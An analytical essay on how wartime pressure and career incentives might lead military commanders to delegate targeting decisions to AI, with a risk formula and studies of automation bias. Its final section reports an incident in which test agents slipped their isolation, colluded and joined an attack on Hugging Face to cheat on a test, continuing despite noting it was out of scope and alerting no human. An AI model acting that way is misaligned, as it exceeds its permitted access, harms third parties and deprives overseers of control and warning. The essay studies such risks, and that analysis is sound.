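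Several writers think the pressure is already growing. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter in a book from a Pentagon research center in Hawaii, argues that competition with China has made American officials fear that hesitation may become a liability. He describes a future in which human commanders are "liability-bearing bottlenecks" who slow the system down and take the blame when it fails. Annett and Giordano (2026), both at the National Defense University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can reduce an institution's tolerance for careful evaluation and debate. But they are writing about how the Pentagon adopts AI, not about how patient a general will be with a colonel, and the Pentagon could hurry to buy software while still giving its officers time to use it.

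The fear may also be exaggerated. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, quotes the engineer Zena Assaad's phrase "fabricated fear of falling behind". Even an unfounded fear could influence officers, as the belief in "zero defects" may have done in peacetime. A few rumors that a colonel had lost command of his brigade for overruling the software might be enough to influence them.

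### Other ways to decide faster

Delegating to AI is only one way to decide faster. A commander can tell subordinates in advance what they may do without asking. A battery commander who already has permission to fire on any missile launcher in a given area doesn't have to wait for headquarters. Marine doctrine calls for junior leaders to act without asking when they have no orders. A larger staff can also work on several problems at once, although it needs more coordination.

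Decision-support systems are probably the strongest alternative. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which finds possible targets in imagery and other data, to do targeting work with about 20 people before 2026. A targeting cell with comparable performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had needed more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them. In both cases, Maven saved labor or time by finding and presenting targets, and humans still made the decisions.

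Russia's experience in Ukraine also supports this alternative. Project Ploughshares reports that Russia introduced Svod, a system that combines information from drones, sensors and battlefield reports, partly because its officers could not make timely decisions. Svod gives commanders and forward units a shared picture of the battlefield so that lower levels can respond sooner, but it leaves decisions to people.

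These alternatives stop working when a human cannot act in time or cannot be reached. A subordinate with full authority is nearly as slow as his general to respond to a missile ten seconds away. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more human control, considers jamming the strongest military case for autonomy. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can continue on its own or become useless, and a larger staff would not help. Such situations might be common in a war with a capable enemy, but they would mostly involve single weapons and defensive systems, so they are a weak reason to delegate decisions about where to send a division.

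A commander also cannot hand over authority that he doesn't have. American policy requires reviewers to check autonomous weapons before they reach the field, and a colonel could hardly decide alone that a targeting system should start firing without approval. His superiors may refuse a request to allow it, knowing that they would answer for the results too. In that case fear of being outpaced matters most among the people who write the rules. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth treated moving too slowly as the greater risk, and the targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggested that the speed of future war might require completely autonomous systems. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior officers wrote procedures telling soldiers to trust AI more than its accuracy justified, those officers would be at fault.

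If superiors refuse to let commanders delegate to AI, that refusal protects a commander from looking slow only while every unit follows it. Once some units have permission to delegate, those without it will look slow and have a reason to ask for it too.

### What a machine's mistake would cost

The claim that a commander would face milder consequences for an AI's error than for slowness has the least evidence of any part of the argument. Filler argues that delegating the execution of a task does not delegate responsibility for it. He compares this to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another. The Navy relieves her anyway, because she was responsible for a crew that should have been able to sail safely without her. By this logic, a commander who let a system strike within limits he had set would answer for what it struck.

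But Filler also worries that leaders will treat AI as a "synthetic scapegoat". A commander who says the system predicted an attack with high confidence may convince himself and others that he had no real choice. Filler thinks this would be an evasion, but if it worked even occasionally, a commander would be less likely to be removed for the machine's error than for his own.

It could also be higher. An investigator might forgive an officer who misread a radar screen under stress but not one who had let a machine decide and was doing something else at the time. Journalists and members of Congress might be harsher still.

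There is little precedent for punishing a commander for an AI system's error, and Filler gives no example. The nearest well-known case is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Kreps writes that the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the plane, but that investigators found the system had worked as designed and operators had misread ambiguous signals. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification. On both accounts, people made the decisive mistake. The Navy let the captain finish his tour in command, which suggests it was quite tolerant of an error of commission that an officer made quickly and under threat. The case doesn't show how the Navy would have treated a captain whose ship had fired by itself.

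Records of AI recommendations would influence how superiors assign blame. Kreps wants each recommendation to be recorded with its time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. Filler thinks such a record makes it easier to hold a commander to account, because it shows what he knew and which options he rejected. Without one, a commander could blame the system for his own error, or his superiors could blame him for a fault in the system, as happened with the torpedoes.

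### The commander's calculation

A simple formula shows how these risks combine. Suppose a commander cares only about keeping his post and can fail in two ways. He can fail by lateness, an error of omission, or by wrongful action, an error of commission. The letters in the formula mean:

- Lh and Ld: the chance of failing by lateness if a human decides (h) or if the commander has delegated the decision (d)
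- Eh and Ed: the chance of failing by wrongful action in the same two situations
- rL: the chance that superiors remove the commander after a failure by lateness
- rH: the chance that they remove him after his own wrongful action
- rD: the chance that they remove him after the machine's wrongful action

If he keeps control, his total risk of removal is rL × Lh + rH × Eh. If he delegates, it is rL × Ld + rD × Ed. Delegation is safer for him when the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

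rL × (Lh − Ld) > rD × Ed − rH × Eh

The left side is the risk the commander avoids by being late less often, and the right side is the risk he adds by answering for the machine's errors instead of his own.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose a human decides too late 20 percent of the time and a delegated system 5 percent (Lh = 0.20, Ld = 0.05). The human acts wrongly 5 percent of the time and the system 12 percent (Eh = 0.05, Ed = 0.12). Only the chances of removal differ between columns.

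| | Peace | War | War, with machine errors punished harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| rL, removal for lateness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rH, removal for the commander's own error | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| rD, removal for the machine's error | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Risk avoided: rL × (Lh − Ld) | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Risk added: rD × Ed − rH × Eh | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| Total risk if he keeps control | 0.050 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
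| Total risk if he delegates | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| Safer choice for his career | Keep control | Delegate | Keep control |

With the same error rates, delegating to the system is bad for the commander's career in peace but good for it in war. If superiors are much harsher about machine errors, delegating is bad for his career in war too. With these numbers, that happens once rD rises above about 0.71.

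The argument therefore does not require superiors to punish caution more than errors of commission. In this example, delegation reduces lateness by 15 percentage points and adds only 7 points of wrongful action, so a commander would be safer delegating even if superiors were equally likely to remove him for any kind of failure. If rH and rD are equal, he is safer delegating whenever rL is more than about half as large. Even at 0.18, roughly the highest rate that the submarine figures of 1942 allow, rL would be high enough to make delegation the safer choice in the wartime column. The shift from peace to war only has to be large enough to make delegation safer.

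The result is much more sensitive to how often a human would be late. Against incoming missiles, Lh might be 0.60. The risk avoided would be 0.275, and the commander should delegate even if superiors punished machine errors harshly. In a slower campaign, Lh might be 0.07. The risk avoided would be only 0.010, and he should keep control even with the lenient wartime penalties. So an officer's career interest would favor delegating in missile defense but not in deliberate strikes, the two cases Talbert distinguishes.

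The best choice for the commander may not be the best for others. With these numbers, delegating lowers the overall failure rate from 25 percent of decisions to 17 percent but more than doubles the share of wrongful actions. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the failures are. Missing a truck is much less serious than hitting a school, yet the formula counts harm only as far as superiors punish it. If systems improved until they made fewer wrongful errors than humans, and superiors treated both kinds of error alike, the right side of the formula would be negative. Delegation would then be the safer choice in peace as well, and fear of being outpaced would have little influence on the decision. Filler argues that a commander who refuses a more precise system in order to feel morally safe accepts harm he could have avoided.

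The formula leaves out a good deal, including most officers' concern for their mission, their troops and the law. Officers also have to guess the removal rates, because no commander has seen how superiors treat an AI's mistakes in a major war. One officer may guess that rD is 0.2 and another that it is 0.8, and they will make opposite choices. The first few cases would probably influence these guesses a great deal. If a general delegated, hit the wrong target and kept his command, others would lower their guesses, while a single well-publicized court-martial would lead them to raise their guesses.

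### Approval that becomes a formality

Commanders could end up delegating without choosing to. A human may still approve every strike but check so little that the system effectively decides.

Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It can cause errors of omission, as when an operator does nothing because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, as when an operator follows bad advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the second Patriot accident of 2003 as an example of how weak a safeguard human action can be. After the Tornado accident, the Army kept the launchers on standby so that a human would have to act before they fired. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system had already classified an American jet as a threat, and it fired automatically. The officer either did not know this would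 happen or forgot in the rush.

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether the aircraft in each of a series of pictures was friendly or enemy. Parts of some aircraft were hidden. The cadets then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

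In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9 percent for the public. Only about half of those trials contained wrong advice, so the rates when the AI was wrong were about twice as high, at an estimated 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is sensible.

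Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to accept because only about half the advice was correct, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice, although they were usually good at the task. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet had already chosen the right answer and kept it. The result for wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

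The experiment's results on training are encouraging, but it left out the pressures most relevant to the argument about fear. The cadets were not racing a rival, and none of them could lose a post for being slow. At most, they earned a small bonus toward their course grade for taking part. They could not make errors of omission, because they always received advice before they could change their answers. The researchers suggest repeating the test with older officers, and it would be worth adding a penalty for lateness for half the group.

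Officers with more at stake in their work have sometimes done worse. In another War College exercise, on 18 July 2025, a team asked an AI system for a plan. About half an hour into the game, the players discovered that the plan ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe the exercise, think the mistake nearly lost the team the game. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. Better models make such errors less often, but that may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

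Talbert describes a different danger, the "triage trap", in which the system shows an officer only one possible target because it has filtered out the others. In automation bias, by contrast, the officer sees several targets but trusts the system's top recommendation too much. Training him to be skeptical does not help much in the triage trap, because he cannot see what the system filtered out. Talbert wants doctrine to require that systems show competing targets and their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

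### Whether command responsibility will hold

Talbert, Project Ploughshares and Americans for Responsible Innovation expect human control to weaken under time pressure unless somebody deliberately protects it. Talbert's reasons come closest to the argument about careers. He writes that speed wins easily "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation", and that better screens and controls cannot preserve judgment if institutions punish officers for using it. Project Ploughshares expects commanders to remain nominally in charge while machines set the pace. It adds that people are biased toward action even when doing nothing would be better, and that a system that keeps proposing targets would encourage this bias.

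The evidence for this drift is disputed. Project Ploughshares cites reports that some decisions about Israeli strikes in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds, and that the human check consisted mainly of confirming that the target was a man. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. On their reading, Israeli commanders decided in advance how much confidence they required before a strike, and used the system accordingly. If so, senior commanders made the important choice when they set the threshold, and the officers approving strikes were applying it. That would still be delegation, but fear among field commanders would not explain it.

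Kahn and colleagues, like Filler, have more confidence in human command. Kahn and colleagues think that training can reduce automation bias and that armed forces wanting AI will not necessarily accept flawed systems. Filler argues that the law already holds the person who authorized the use of force responsible, so any gap in accountability comes from the choices of institutions. He thinks commanders exercise control mainly during planning, when they decide what a system may attack, where and under what conditions. On that view, a commander can legitimately let a system act quickly within well-chosen limits, but setting those limits carelessly is a failure of command. Annett and Giordano agree that commanders should remain responsible, but they say doctrine still has to ensure this.

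The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Filler is mostly explaining who ought to answer for a strike, while Talbert is predicting how officers will behave when their speed is being measured. A commander can be fully responsible in law and still find it safer to delegate. In the wartime column of the table, he is legally responsible for every machine error but delegates anyway, because superiors remove him for only one in five of those errors. Filler's principle would change his behavior only if superiors enforced it often enough, and it isn't clear that they would during a war, when they need commanders and want results.

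Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defenses that have to act immediately. The group bases the figure on research suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after seven. Some of that research was a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and an officer judging whether a building is a headquarters or a clinic surely needs longer. The rule would still help protect American commanders' careers, since nobody could blame them for taking the five seconds the law required, but an enemy without such a rule could still act faster.

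Talbert's proposals are aimed more directly at judgment:

- One person finds the target, and a different person approves the strike.
- The officer records his own view before the system reveals how confident it is.
- Whoever approves a strike states the reason for it in one sentence.
- Questioning a recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it.

Each adds some delay, so an officer who feared being slow would be tempted to skip them or do them without real thought, as Talbert admits. They would probably last only if superiors counted a well-reasoned pause in an officer's favor. In the formula, that means lowering rL for commanders who can explain why they waited.

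### Systems that exceed their authority

Delegation also assumes that a system will stay within the limits a commander has set, and an incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt it. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how to cheat on the test. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack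 was out of scope, then wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the long records and warned that it had made mistakes. These agents were not weapons, and many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so the incident cannot show how often a military system would break its limits. It does show a weakness in the formula, which treats each wrongful action as a separate event with its own small probability, because hundreds of copies of similar software made the same wrong choice within hours. If delegated weapons did the same, a commander could face many wrongful strikes at once and might learn of them only after they had landed.
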